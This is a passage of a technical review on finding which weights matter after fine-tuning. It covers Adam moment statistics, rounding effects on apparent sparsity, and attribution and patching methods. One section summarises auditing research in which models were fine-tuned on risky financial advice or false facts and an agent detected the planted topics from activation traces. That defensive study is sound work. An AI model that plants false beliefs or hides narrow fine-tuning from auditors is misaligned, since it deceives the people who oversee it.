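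That test was easy to pass, though, because the learning rate doesn't appear in the formula for v. The schedule can affect v only by changing the weights at which the model computes its gradients, and at these learning rates the weights hardly move. The control didn't vary the batch size or the optimizer, and there were no repeat runs with other random seeds. The task models also differed in how they were trained. The maths run had about 2,600 steps, the code run had 1,100, and the instruction-following run had 230 and used twice the learning rate of the others. A ratio of 3 between two of these models could come from any of these differences.

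The shared part of the pattern could come from the base model, but it could also come from learning the chat format. All five runs used the same chat template, with the same markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, and the base model had no chat training, so every run involved learning this format. A run on plain text, without the template, would help to separate the two sources.

The masks that Fast Fisher Grafting makes from v and displacement overlap too, but some overlap would occur by chance. In the first layer's query and key matrices, the maths, code and instruction masks agreed on reverting up to 97.8% of the changes. Three unrelated masks that each reverted 99% of the changes, as the maths mask did, would agree on reverting about 97%. The clearest differences between tasks were in layers 17 to 31, where the masks had almost no overlap in some regions of the value and output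 matrices. Mahdavinia and colleagues interpret these regions as attention heads that specialize in one task. It is hard to know how stable the regions are without repeat runs on the same task.

### Why v describes features more than single weights

The plots of v consist largely of horizontal and vertical bands, which follow from how a model computes gradients. Each weight in a matrix connects an input feature j to an output feature i. For a single token, the weight's gradient is the input's activation x times an error signal δ, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that output:

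```
gradient of weight (i, j) for one token = δᵢ xⱼ
v of weight (i, j) ≈ constant × (average δᵢ²) × (average xⱼ²)
```

The second line holds if different tokens push the weight in unrelated directions and the size of δ is unrelated to the size of x. A weight then has a high v because its input feature is usually large or its output feature usually gets strong error signals, so v reflects nothing specific to the connection between the two. The base model largely determines how large its activations are, which would also explain why v looks so similar across tasks.

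Mahdavinia and colleagues used the stable rank to measure how closely v fits this form. The stable rank is 1 for a matrix that is exactly a row factor times a column factor. It was below 1.3 in every layer of the maths and code models, so the best approximation of this form accounts for at least 77% of the sum of v's squared entries. Large entries dominate that sum, so the fit could be much worse for weights with a small v.

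Keeping only row and column sums reduced the stored second moments from 29.9 GB to 12.6 MB. This lowered the merged model's score from 0.582 to 0.571, a loss of about a third of the method's advantage over plain averaging. Nearly all of the drop came from instruction following, which fell from 0.664 to 0.614. Details of individual weights may matter for that skill, but a difference of about 27 prompts on one benchmark isn't strong evidence.

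*AdamPM* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar structure in pretraining. In a LLaMA model of 130 million weights, a few row-and-column products captured v much better than the gradient or m. In a model of 1.3 billion weights, averaging v over groups of eight neighbouring weights did no harm, with a perplexity of 14.73 compared with 14.83 for ordinary Adam. Using a single value for each row raised perplexity to 15.54, so the optimizer benefits from differences between input features. Averaging m, the first moment, in the same way hurt performance substantially, so m seems to hold more detail about single weights than v does, though only from the most recent batches.

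The wide variation in v that Kalra and colleagues found when fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B is compatible with a stable rank near 1. They tested whether the values in a row or column are close to their average, and values that are products of a row factor and a column factor can fail that test. For example, row factors of 1 and 100 and column factors of 1 and 100 give exactly the values 1, 100, 100 and 10,000, which vary a hundredfold along every row and column.

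Some of the variation comes from the architecture. In GPT-style pretraining, Kalra and colleagues found that v differs between attention heads in the query and key matrices, and between tokens in the embedding matrix. In *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, Zhou and colleagues studied a Llama-style model of 20 million weights and found √v at or below 10⁻⁶ for 40% to 71% of the embedding weights and 38% to 63% of the output matrix weights, but for far fewer weights in the layers between. A mask that ranks all weights together by v would probably leave out most of the embedding weights on any task.

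### Large gradients on small weights

The original sizes of the weights may also create a pattern that has little to do with the task. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) plotted gradients against weights for BERT-base, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and for ViT-Large, an image classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. In both models, the largest gradients tended to fall on small weights, except in the final classification layer. The pattern was weaker when they trained ViT-Large from random weights.

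If this holds generally, a map based on v would favour small weights on every task. A map based on displacement would be less affected under Adam.

Some of the pattern may arise simply because most weights are small. Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues measured its strength with a ratio:

```
r = median size of the 0.01% of weights with the largest gradients
    / size of the largest weight among the 80% with the smallest gradients
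```

A low r is supposed to mean that large gradients fall on small weights. In the reported attention matrices, r was between 0.04 and 0.20 for ViT-Tiny and between 0.009 and 0.07 for ViT-Large. But r compares a typical weight with an extreme one, so it is far below 1 even if gradients and weights are unrelated. In that case, normally distributed weights would give an r of about 0.15 for ViT-Tiny and 0.13 for ViT-Large. The ViT-Tiny results are close to this, and the ViT-Large results are clearly lower, although a few unusually large weights could also produce a low r.

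Weight size affects how well weights can learn. Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to classify sentiment while updating only the smallest weights, only the largest, or the same number chosen at random. Accuracy was highest with the smallest weights and lowest with the largest. None of these selection rules uses information about the task, so a mask that contains many small weights could pass a test of trainability for a reason unrelated to the task. The random control in such a test should match the mask in both the number of weights and their original sizes.

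### Change increases towards the output on almost every task

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) compares activations at seven depths before and after fine-tuning. The study covers 240 runs on 15 models, most of them transformers, with up to 6.9 billion weights. In 189 of 190 runs with standard training, the change in activations increased towards the output, regardless of the task. So if late layers stand out in a map, that alone is weak evidence about a particular task.

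To test how much the pattern depends on the size of the weight changes, Billa retrained five models on four objectives each, with steps of equal relative size in every layer. After each AdamW step, the program rescaled each layer's change to 0.1% of the overall size of that layer's weights, keeping its direction. The table gives the slope of the activation change against depth, which is positive if the change grows towards the output. Contrastive training here means SimCSE, which trains a model to give similar sentences similar activations and different sentences different ones.

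| Model | Language modelling, standard | Language modelling, equal steps | Contrastive, standard | Contrastive, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| OPT-125M | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.11 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

With equal steps, 13 of the 20 slopes across all four objectives stayed positive. The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases for BERT, OPT and GPT-2, in which the feed-forward part of each layer takes the output of the attention part. It did so in only 3 of 8 cases for Pythia and CodeGen, in which the two parts run in parallel, and one of those three slopes was only 0.02. This difference did not hold at larger scale, where the slope with equal steps and language modelling was 0.10 in OPT-1.3B and 0.27 in Pythia-1.4B.

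Billa attributes a slope that survives to structure in the model and the rest to larger gradients in later layers. The second explanation is incomplete, because Adam removes most of the effect of gradient size. The standard setting also lowered the learning rate by 5% for each layer further from the output, but this can't be the whole explanation either, since the slopes were also positive when all layers had the same rate.

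A simpler alternative to the first explanation is that a change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer, so differences in activations can build up towards the output even if all layers' weights change equally. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about where the weights changed. In the Llama models, the masks based on displacement and on v both kept the most changes in the middle layers.

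The profiles did contain some information about the task. In eight of nine models, the slope tended to be steeper for objectives further from the model's original training. Billa measured this distance by comparing gradients before any fine-tuning. How far the change spread through the network depended more on architecture. The last of the seven depths accounted for 41% of the total change in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160M and 98% in GPT-2 medium.

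### The same task with a different optimizer

Two optimizers can solve the same problem with different weights. Suppose a model multiplies the inputs 3 and 1 by one weight each, adds the results, and is trained to output 10. Both weights start at zero. Qu and colleagues derive which weights simplified versions of Adam and Muon reach on such problems if the learning rate shrinks gradually. Simplified Adam, which uses only the gradient's sign, moves both weights to 2.5, while simplified Muon moves them to 3 and 1. Both models output 10, but a displacement map gives the weights equal scores in the first case and scores of 3 and 1 in the second.

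The optimizer also has a strong effect in large models. Qu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 2-7B with each optimizer, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They used cosine distance to measure how far the weights had moved, with 0 meaning that the weights still point in their original direction.

| Training data | Score with Adam | Score with Muon | Muon's distance, relative to Adam's |
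|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 61.7 | 57.4 | 5.6 to 7.4 times, both tasks |
| Code | 35.6 | 34.4 | 5.6 to 7.4 times, both tasks |
| General instructions (tested on common sense) | 67.5 | 67.6 | 0.65 to 0.75 times |

On code, the difference between Adam's and Muon's scores was within the variation between runs, but Muon moved the weights several times further, so the extra distance doesn't reflect extra learning. Some of it may reflect damage to other abilities, since after maths training the average score on common-sense tests fell from 63.5 to 56.8 with Adam and to 55.4 with Muon. With LoRA, Muon moved the weights only 0.2 to 0.8 times as far as Adam on maths and code. These figures cover the whole model, so they don't show whether the two optimizers would rank the same weights highest.

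The pretraining optimizer also matters. Qu and colleagues pretrained one model of 561 million weights with Adam and another with Muon, then fine-tuned each with both optimizers. Each model reached lower perplexity when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it. They suggest that Adam and Muon leave different structures in the weights, and that switching optimizers disrupts those structures. A map of task-relevant weights from a fine-tuning run may therefore partly reflect how well the optimizer suits the base model.

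### Traces of narrow training data

The training data can also leave a strong trace that isn't the skill. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as risky financial advice or documents containing false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into related words. Adding the differences to the model's activations while it generated text pushed the text towards the topic of the training data.

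An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, with at most five prompts to each pair of models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, with up to 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues' explanation is that all the training examples share a topic, so a model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference between the two models and replaced it with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. On ordinary text it fell in two of the three, as expected if the constant signal is a form of overfitting.

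Adding 4,000 samples of ordinary text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents made the trace much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. Mixing in ordinary text also made the models learn the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

These experiments measured activations, but the same thing could plausibly happen in an update signature. If every batch rewards the same signal, some weights get gradients of the same sign throughout the run, and Adam moves those weights furthest. The weights that move furthest might then reflect the topic or format of the data. A signature that looks clear after training on one narrow dataset could fade with more varied data, even if the model learns the skill equally well.

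### Subtracting a baseline from other tasks

Comparing a task with other tasks can separate the specific part of a pattern from the shared part. For v, the natural comparison is a ratio, which becomes a difference of logarithms:

```
specificity of weight i for task t
  = log v(t, i) − average of log v(u, i) over the other tasks u
```

Subtracting the median of these scores within each matrix then removes differences in overall gradient size. In this made-up example, the last column gives the maths value divided by the geometric mean of the other two, which is equivalent to subtracting logarithms.

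| Weight | v for maths | v for code | v for instructions | Maths relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 10,000 | 6,400 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A has the highest v for all three tasks. After the subtraction, only B stands out for maths, even though its v is 200 times smaller than A's.

Displacement has a sign, so the baseline can be the ordinary average of the other tasks' displacements. If maths training moves a weight by +0.004 and the other tasks move it by +0.003 on average, the part specific to maths is +0.001. Runs of different lengths need rescaling first, or the longest run will seem to have the most specific changes. The baseline runs should also use the same base model, optimizer, batch size and text format as the run under study, so that differences in setup aren't mistaken for effects of the task.

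The subtraction leaves small differences between similar numbers, so variation between runs matters more. Repeating each task with different seeds and a different order of examples would show how large a difference can arise by chance. Mahdavinia and colleagues' five models are enough to calculate the baseline, but they repeated only the code task. Both code runs used the same data and differed only in schedule, so they probably understate the normal variation.

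A baseline also removes whatever the tasks really share. If maths and code rely on the same weights for step-by-step reasoning, those weights get a low specificity score for both tasks, even if reverting them would destroy both skills.

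## Does a weight that looks unchanged play no part?

A displacement map assigns zero to any weight whose saved value is the same before and after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, these can be most of the model's weights. The optimizer usually did move them, but by amounts too small to survive rounding when the developer saved the model.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In most forms of reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Some related methods, such as DPO, train on pairs of better and worse answers instead.

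### The evidence for a small subnetwork

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models from before and after reinforcement learning, covering ten models and seven algorithms, including DPO. It counted a weight as unchanged if its two saved values differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning changed about 5% to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

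*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) draws the same contrast, reporting that 5% to 15% of weights are unchanged after supervised fine-tuning. But its models and figures largely repeat those of Mukherjee and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

The changed weights were spread over nearly all matrices, and they overlapped between runs. Two DPO runs with different random seeds each changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. The overlap was also greater than expected by chance between runs on different data.

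Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training on the same data with all but the changed weights frozen. The average test score was 41.9 with DPO, compared with 40.3 for full training. With PRIME, another of the seven algorithms, it was 72.2, compared with 69.8. The changed weights can therefore be trained on their own, but they did not test a random mask, so it is unclear whether the choice of weights mattered.

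They also report that every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value after full training. This is a weak test, because the learning rate was 0.0000005. A weight would need 200 full steps in one direction to move 0.0001, so most weights in the original model might also have been within 0.0001 of their values after full training.

The changes to each matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they don't reduce to a few row-and-column patterns. Random noise also has nearly full rank, so this is weak evidence about how the model learned. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) counted the directions in a supervised update to Qwen2.5-0.5B and got 97% of full rank, compared with 99.6% for noise. Stable rank, which gives more weight to strong directions, was 4.5 times lower for the update than for noise.

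### How rounding hides a change

Developers often save models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.01, stored values are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight has to move about 0.00003 before it rounds to a different value. At a learning rate of 0.000001, typical of reinforcement learning, that takes about 31 full steps in one direction.

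| Size of weight | Gap between stored values | Full steps needed | Chance that noise alone changes the saved value in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000008 | 4 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.00006 | 31 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 244 | almost zero |
| 0.6 | 0.004 | 1,950 | almost zero |

The last column uses the earlier estimate that noise typically moves a weight by about 32 learning rates in 1,000 steps. Noise alone would visibly change many small weights but almost no large ones. This bias is separate from any tendency of small weights to have large gradients.

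The tolerance of 0.00001 hides more changes, but only in weights smaller than about 0.002, where stored values are less than 0.00001 apart. The number hidden varies greatly between models. When Mukherjee and colleagues lowered the tolerance to 0.00000001, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 96.0% to 71.8% in one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in a third.

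In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by counting a weight as unchanged only if its bfloat16 value was exactly the same. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore present in the saved files, whatever its cause.

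### When rounding erases the training itself

Many training programs keep a master copy of the weights in 32-bit precision and round it to bfloat16 only for computation. Small steps add up in the master copy, and the rounded value eventually changes. Without a master copy, the program adds each step directly to the bfloat16 weight, and rounding erases steps that are too small. Steps of 0.000001 can then never move a weight larger than about 0.0005, however many point the same way. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 95% of the weights in each of five language models were larger than that.

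The lost steps can matter a great deal. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) trained two robot-control models on demonstrations using AdamW. The table shows the share of simulated tasks the models completed. In the runs without a master copy, most or all of the trainable weights were in bfloat16.

| Model | Learning rate | Without 32-bit copy | With 32-bit copy |
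|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.0001 | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | 0.000025 | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The gap in the first row shrank to 4.2 points when the robot planned its movements more often. The lower learning rates left even the better models undertrained, which may exaggerate the gaps in those rows. Still, every run with the 32-bit copy beat every comparable run without it.

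Singh also found that rounding erased at least 79% of the updates in SmolVLA training at a learning rate of 0.0001, because most Adam steps are much smaller than the learning rate. If the steps had been as large as the learning rate, rounding would have left only 12% of the model's main trainable weights unchanged. The training loss kept falling in the affected runs, so it was little help in detecting the problem.

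Singh checked 12 open codebases for robot models. Nine had a default or documented recipe without a master copy, though 5 of these trained only LoRA matrices, at learning rates high enough for full-sized steps to survive. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training language models directly in bfloat16 requires a larger learning rate to make up for the lost steps.

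### Precision and learning rate

The clearest evidence that precision causes the apparent sparsity comes from comparing the same training step across several number formats. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SparseRL-Sync* for Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Number format | Weights that changed in an average step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master copy | 99.5% |
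| FP16 (finer than bfloat16) | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| FP8 (coarser than bfloat16) | 0.07% |

The bfloat16 and 32-bit figures were nearly the same in four other reinforcement-learning set-ups. Miahi and Belilovsky likewise found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, while about 99% of the bfloat16 values did not change. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that only 1.27% of the Qwen3-8B weights that moved in 32-bit precision also changed in bfloat16.

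These figures describe single steps, but changes can accumulate over a run, and Altaf's experiments cover whole runs. In a first round that stored the weights in bfloat16, 77% to 98% of them never changed. After Altaf switched to 32-bit storage, at most 0.001% stayed the same in any run. That includes the runs with DPO, one of the seven algorithms that had seemed to train a small subnetwork. Zhu and colleagues cite other researchers who found that most of the sparsity disappeared with 32-bit storage, although performance didn't improve.

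The learning rate determines how often a step is large enough to change a weight visibly. When Zhu and colleagues raised it, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky consider it the main factor, and found that rates above about 0.000005 made their GRPO runs unstable. Supervised fine-tuning often uses 0.00001. At that rate, a weight of 0.01 needs only about three full steps to change visibly, instead of 31. This difference could explain much of the contrast between the two kinds of training. A fair comparison would use the same learning rate, number of steps and precision for both.

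### Does reinforcement learning itself matter?

Mukherjee and colleagues originally attributed the sparsity of the updates to training data that resembles the model's own output. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the usual limits on how far the model can drift made almost no difference. But they don't report the learning rates for the runs on familiar and unfamiliar data, and a difference in those rates could have produced the same result.

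Their follow-up study, *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), suggests another way the type of training could matter. The cosine similarity between Adam's first moment, m, and the next gradient was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. If successive gradients are unrelated, more steps cancel, and fewer weights move far enough to show a change. However, a few weights with very large, steady gradients could account for the supervised figure, so it may not describe a typical weight.

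The follow-up also attributes the sparsity to tiny updates combined with rounding. This explanation is much closer to the other 2026 findings than the original one was.

### Does the base model choose which weights change?

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the sparsity visible, but they argue that the base model's structure steers reinforcement learning towards particular weights. They compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model using different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of one layer, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 43% expected by chance.

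Weight size alone could produce most of this overlap. Suppose weights and their true displacements both follow bell curves, and displacements are unrelated to weight size and to the displacements in other runs. Small weights would still be the most likely to change visibly in every run. At the density of Zhu and colleagues' runs, this predicts an overlap of about 55%, close to the observed 58%. For the two DPO runs with different seeds, the same calculation predicts that 63% of the changed weights would be shared, and the observed figure is 60.5%. These are rough estimates, but they show that a large overlap doesn't require a shared subnetwork that learns the task.

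Zhu and colleagues tested their explanation by rotating some of the matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, which changed the individual weights but not the model's output. After reinforcement learning, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere. This shows that the pattern depends on how the base model's weights are arranged. But rotation also changes which weights are small, so the rounding explanation predicts the same result.

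Zhu and colleagues also found that the changed weights tended to be small and tended not to be "principal" weights, the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix. Rounding would produce both patterns if principal weights are usually large. They argue that precision can't be the whole cause because their training program keeps its optimizer records in 32-bit precision. That prevents small steps from being lost during training, but rounding the saved values to bfloat16 still hides them.

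The maps also show stripes along whole rows and columns. Weight size would explain these stripes only if some rows or columns have smaller weights than others. Comparing the 32-bit displacements of different runs, or comparing only weights of similar size, would distinguish between the two explanations.

Training can also change the same parts of two models in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared two models trained with reinforcement learning and found that their updates to the same layer were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. A mask that records only whether a weight changed would not show this difference.

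### What an unchanged weight can still do

If a weight's saved value is exactly the same before and after training, reverting it does nothing, so it carries none of the change from fine-tuning. But the new skill may still depend on the weight's pretrained value, which ablation would remove.

A weight that counts as unchanged only because of a tolerance is different, since reverting it does alter the model. In the model whose unchanged share fell from 96.0% to 71.8%, about a quarter of all weights had changed by amounts that the looser tolerance ignored. Each change was tiny, but together they could matter. Reverting all of them at once would be a simple way to test this, but Mukherjee and colleagues don't report doing so.

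A visible change also doesn't show that a weight was needed. In the follow-up study, Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths with AdamW and with plain gradient descent. AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights and gradient descent only 0.01%, yet the trained models' average scores were 55.6 and 55.8. Adam's normalized steps probably moved many weights with small gradients far enough to show a change. The study used the 0.00001 tolerance again, so the count for gradient descent may leave out many changes to small weights. Grafting only the 0.01% of weights that gradient descent visibly changed into the original model would show whether they are enough on their own.

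## Do gradients and activation patching point to the same weights?

Gradient attribution and activation patching examine the model directly, so they can show which weights a skill depends on even when fine-tuning left those weights unchanged. No record of the fine-tuning run can show this. Gradient attribution uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the model affects its output. Activation patching changes a part's activations and measures the effect on the output.

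If an update signature marks the weights a task depends on, it should select roughly the same parts of the model as these methods. In the comparisons so far, agreement is usually better than chance but small. The evidence is also indirect, because none of the five closest studies ranks the weights of a large language model both by Adam's m or v and by patching on the same task.

### Scoring weights by their gradients

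The simplest score is the size of a weight's gradient. A researcher runs the model on a set of task examples, computes the loss, and works backwards through the model to get the slope for every weight. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, use two versions:

```
size of the average gradient = | average of g over the examples |
average squared gradient     = average of g² over the examples
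```

The average gradient and the average squared gradient correspond to Adam's m and v, except that the model stays fixed while the researcher collects the gradients. The average squared gradient is the empirical Fisher. In the experiments, about 50 forward and backward passes were enough and took less than ten seconds.

The size of a gradient doesn't reflect how far ablation or reversion would move the weight. Multiplying the gradient by the weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were ablated (set to zero), and multiplying it by the weight's displacement estimates the change if the weight were reverted. In the earlier example of a weight that moved from 0.500 to 0.501, a gradient of −0.1 gives an estimated rise in the loss of about 0.05 for ablation and 0.0001 for reversion.

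Both estimates assume that the slope stays constant along the way. At a minimum of the loss, every gradient is zero, so the estimated damage is zero even for weights the model can't do without. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline to the actual value:

```
score = (value − baseline) × average gradient along the path
```

The baseline can be zero or the value before fine-tuning. In the table, fine-tuning has moved two weights, a and b, from 0 to 1. The target output is 1, and the loss is the squared error. The table shows the sizes of the scores for a only.

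| Output of the model | Gradient times displacement, after training | Integrated gradients | Rise in loss when a is reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a × b | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients divides the whole fall in the loss between the two weights, which the final gradient can't do. But it gives a weight with a backup the same score as a weight the model can't work without. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about this kind of failure, which shows that linear methods whose scores add up to the total change can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes.

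### Patching activations

Activation patching starts from two prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose the original prompt is "Anna and Ben were in the kitchen. Anna gave a drink to", so the answer is "Ben". In the altered prompt, Ben gives the drink and the answer is "Anna". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its output from the altered prompt.
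3. Measure how far the model's preference for "Ben" over "Anna" falls.
4. Repeat this for every component, and average over many pairs of prompts.

A large fall means the component carries information about who gave the drink. A component that only handles grammar gets a low score, even if the model couldn't answer without it, because its output is the same for both prompts. The result therefore depends on which altered prompt is used.

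Activation patching takes a separate forward pass for each component. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1,000 attention heads but 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so testing every neuron takes a lot of compute. Components can also substitute for each other, and testing every combination of n components would take 2ⁿ passes.

Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients:

```
effect of patching ≈ (altered activation − original activation)
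                     × gradient of the output with respect to the activation
```

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all components at once.

The gradient estimate can be far off when the slope changes between the two activations. Suppose the output is min(1, a), and the activation a is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching in the altered activation lowers the output from 1 to 0. The slope at the original activation is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. The slope at the altered activation is 1, so the estimated fall is 3. Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the path, which is one third, and gives the correct fall of 1.

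In practice, researchers average over only a few points. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses five. In the example above, five evenly spaced points would give a fall of 0.6 or 1.2, depending on which end of the path they include.

Arora and colleagues compared the rankings from several methods on four language models with up to 8 billion weights. Patching agreed fairly well with the better gradient methods, including one that samples random points along the path. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly but disagreed about the feed-forward blocks. Those blocks hold about 70% of the weights in a model like Llama 3.1 8B, so the disagreement matters for locating weights.

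Their own method learns the scores. At each training step, it leaves a random number of the top-scoring components unpatched, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original output. On a benchmark of how well the top-ranked components preserve the output, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry and about 0.25 expected from a random ranking. For neurons and other small components, they raised Adam's ε to 0.01, because Adam's updates don't depend on the size of the gradient when ε is small.

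### From components to weights

A neuron's activation depends on a whole row of weights, often thousands of them, so patching the activation doesn't show which individual weights matter.

Two recent methods test the weights more directly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) sets a single weight to zero and compares the model's predictions at every position in a text, which takes a separate run for each weight. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits weight matrices into smaller parts and learns how much each part matters for one behaviour on one prompt. Many parts that mattered for the model's full output did not matter for that behaviour.

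| Method | What it scores | Data and training it needs | Cost | Does it intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update signature | Weights | Records or checkpoints from fine-tuning | Little, once the run is finished | No |
| Gradient size | Weights | Task examples | One forward and one backward pass per example | No |
| Gradient times weight | Weights | Task examples | The same | No, it estimates an ablation |
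| Integrated gradients | Weights, neurons or connections | Task examples and a baseline | One forward and one backward pass per point on the path | No |
| Activation patching | Neurons, larger components or connections | Pairs of prompts | One forward pass per component | Yes |
| Attribution patching | Neurons, larger components or connections | Pairs of prompts | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components | No, it estimates patching |
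| Learned scores | Usually neurons, larger components or connections | Pairs of prompts, and training for the scores | Often thousands of training steps | Yes |
| Ablating single weights | Weights | Ordinary text | One run per weight | Yes |

### Where the model learned and what it uses now

Update statistics show where fine-tuning changed the model, while patching shows what the model uses for a particular computation, including what it learned in pretraining. An update signature also gives one ranking for the whole training run, but patching gives a different ranking for each kind of prompt.

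Fine-tuning a model on a skill it already has produces small gradients. In the one-weight model used earlier for the Fisher information, raising the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the squared gradient 2,500 times smaller. The weight's v is then tiny even if the weight is essential to the skill.

*Sample-Adaptive Zeroth-Order Post-Training* (2026) shows the same effect in RoBERTa-large, trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. It reports the ratio of each example's gradient size to the average over all examples. For the phrase "over-dramatic at times", the ratio fell from 3.1 to 0.2 as the model learned to classify it correctly. For "smug grin", which the model kept getting wrong, it rose from 2.9 to 11.2.

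Displacement is harder to predict because Adam takes nearly full steps even for small gradients if they keep the same sign. If the model's probabilities are already about right, a weight's gradients have no consistent sign and the weight mostly drifts with the noise. In that case, a displacement map shows neither new learning nor the weights behind the existing skill.

Fine-tuning can change how a model performs a skill it already has. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly measured the effects of connections between components while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The important components shifted even when the task was choosing between "he" and "she", where accuracy was already above 85%. They generally shifted less on mastered tasks than on others. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving feed-forward blocks.

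Their measure sums the absolute changes over all connections, so random errors in the measured effects also count as change. The totals therefore probably overstate the real reorganization.

Broader post-training seems to leave the importance of most neurons largely unchanged. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) measured the importance of neurons in OLMoE and Instella, two models that use only some of their feed-forward blocks for each token. The median correlation between importance before and after a stage of post-training was above 0.99. The correlation was lowest for supervised fine-tuning, at 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. Most of what patching finds in such a model was therefore already there before fine-tuning, so a record of the fine-tuning updates can't capture it.

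### Update directions in small transformers

*Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of Adam's updates with gradients. It examines directions that combine many weights, in two-layer transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic modulo 97. These models first memorize the training examples and only later learn to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking.

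Xu saved each model every 25 steps and calculated how its 131,072 attention weights had changed between saves. Xu extracted the three main directions of movement from 20 consecutive changes, then did the same with gradients computed on a fixed batch of examples at each save.

Xu tested a direction by moving the attention weights slightly along it and measuring the effect on the model's features. Xu used the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the input as a stand-in for features. The table gives the highest ratio of the chosen directions' squared effect to that of random directions.

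| Task | AdamW updates, one run | Gradients, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 9.0 | 220 |
| Subtraction | 3.5 | 191 |
| Multiplication | 3.5 | 215 |
| a² + b² | 3.6 | 121 |

Because the effects are squared, a ratio of 9 means the features moved about three times as far, and a ratio of 220 means about 15 times as far.

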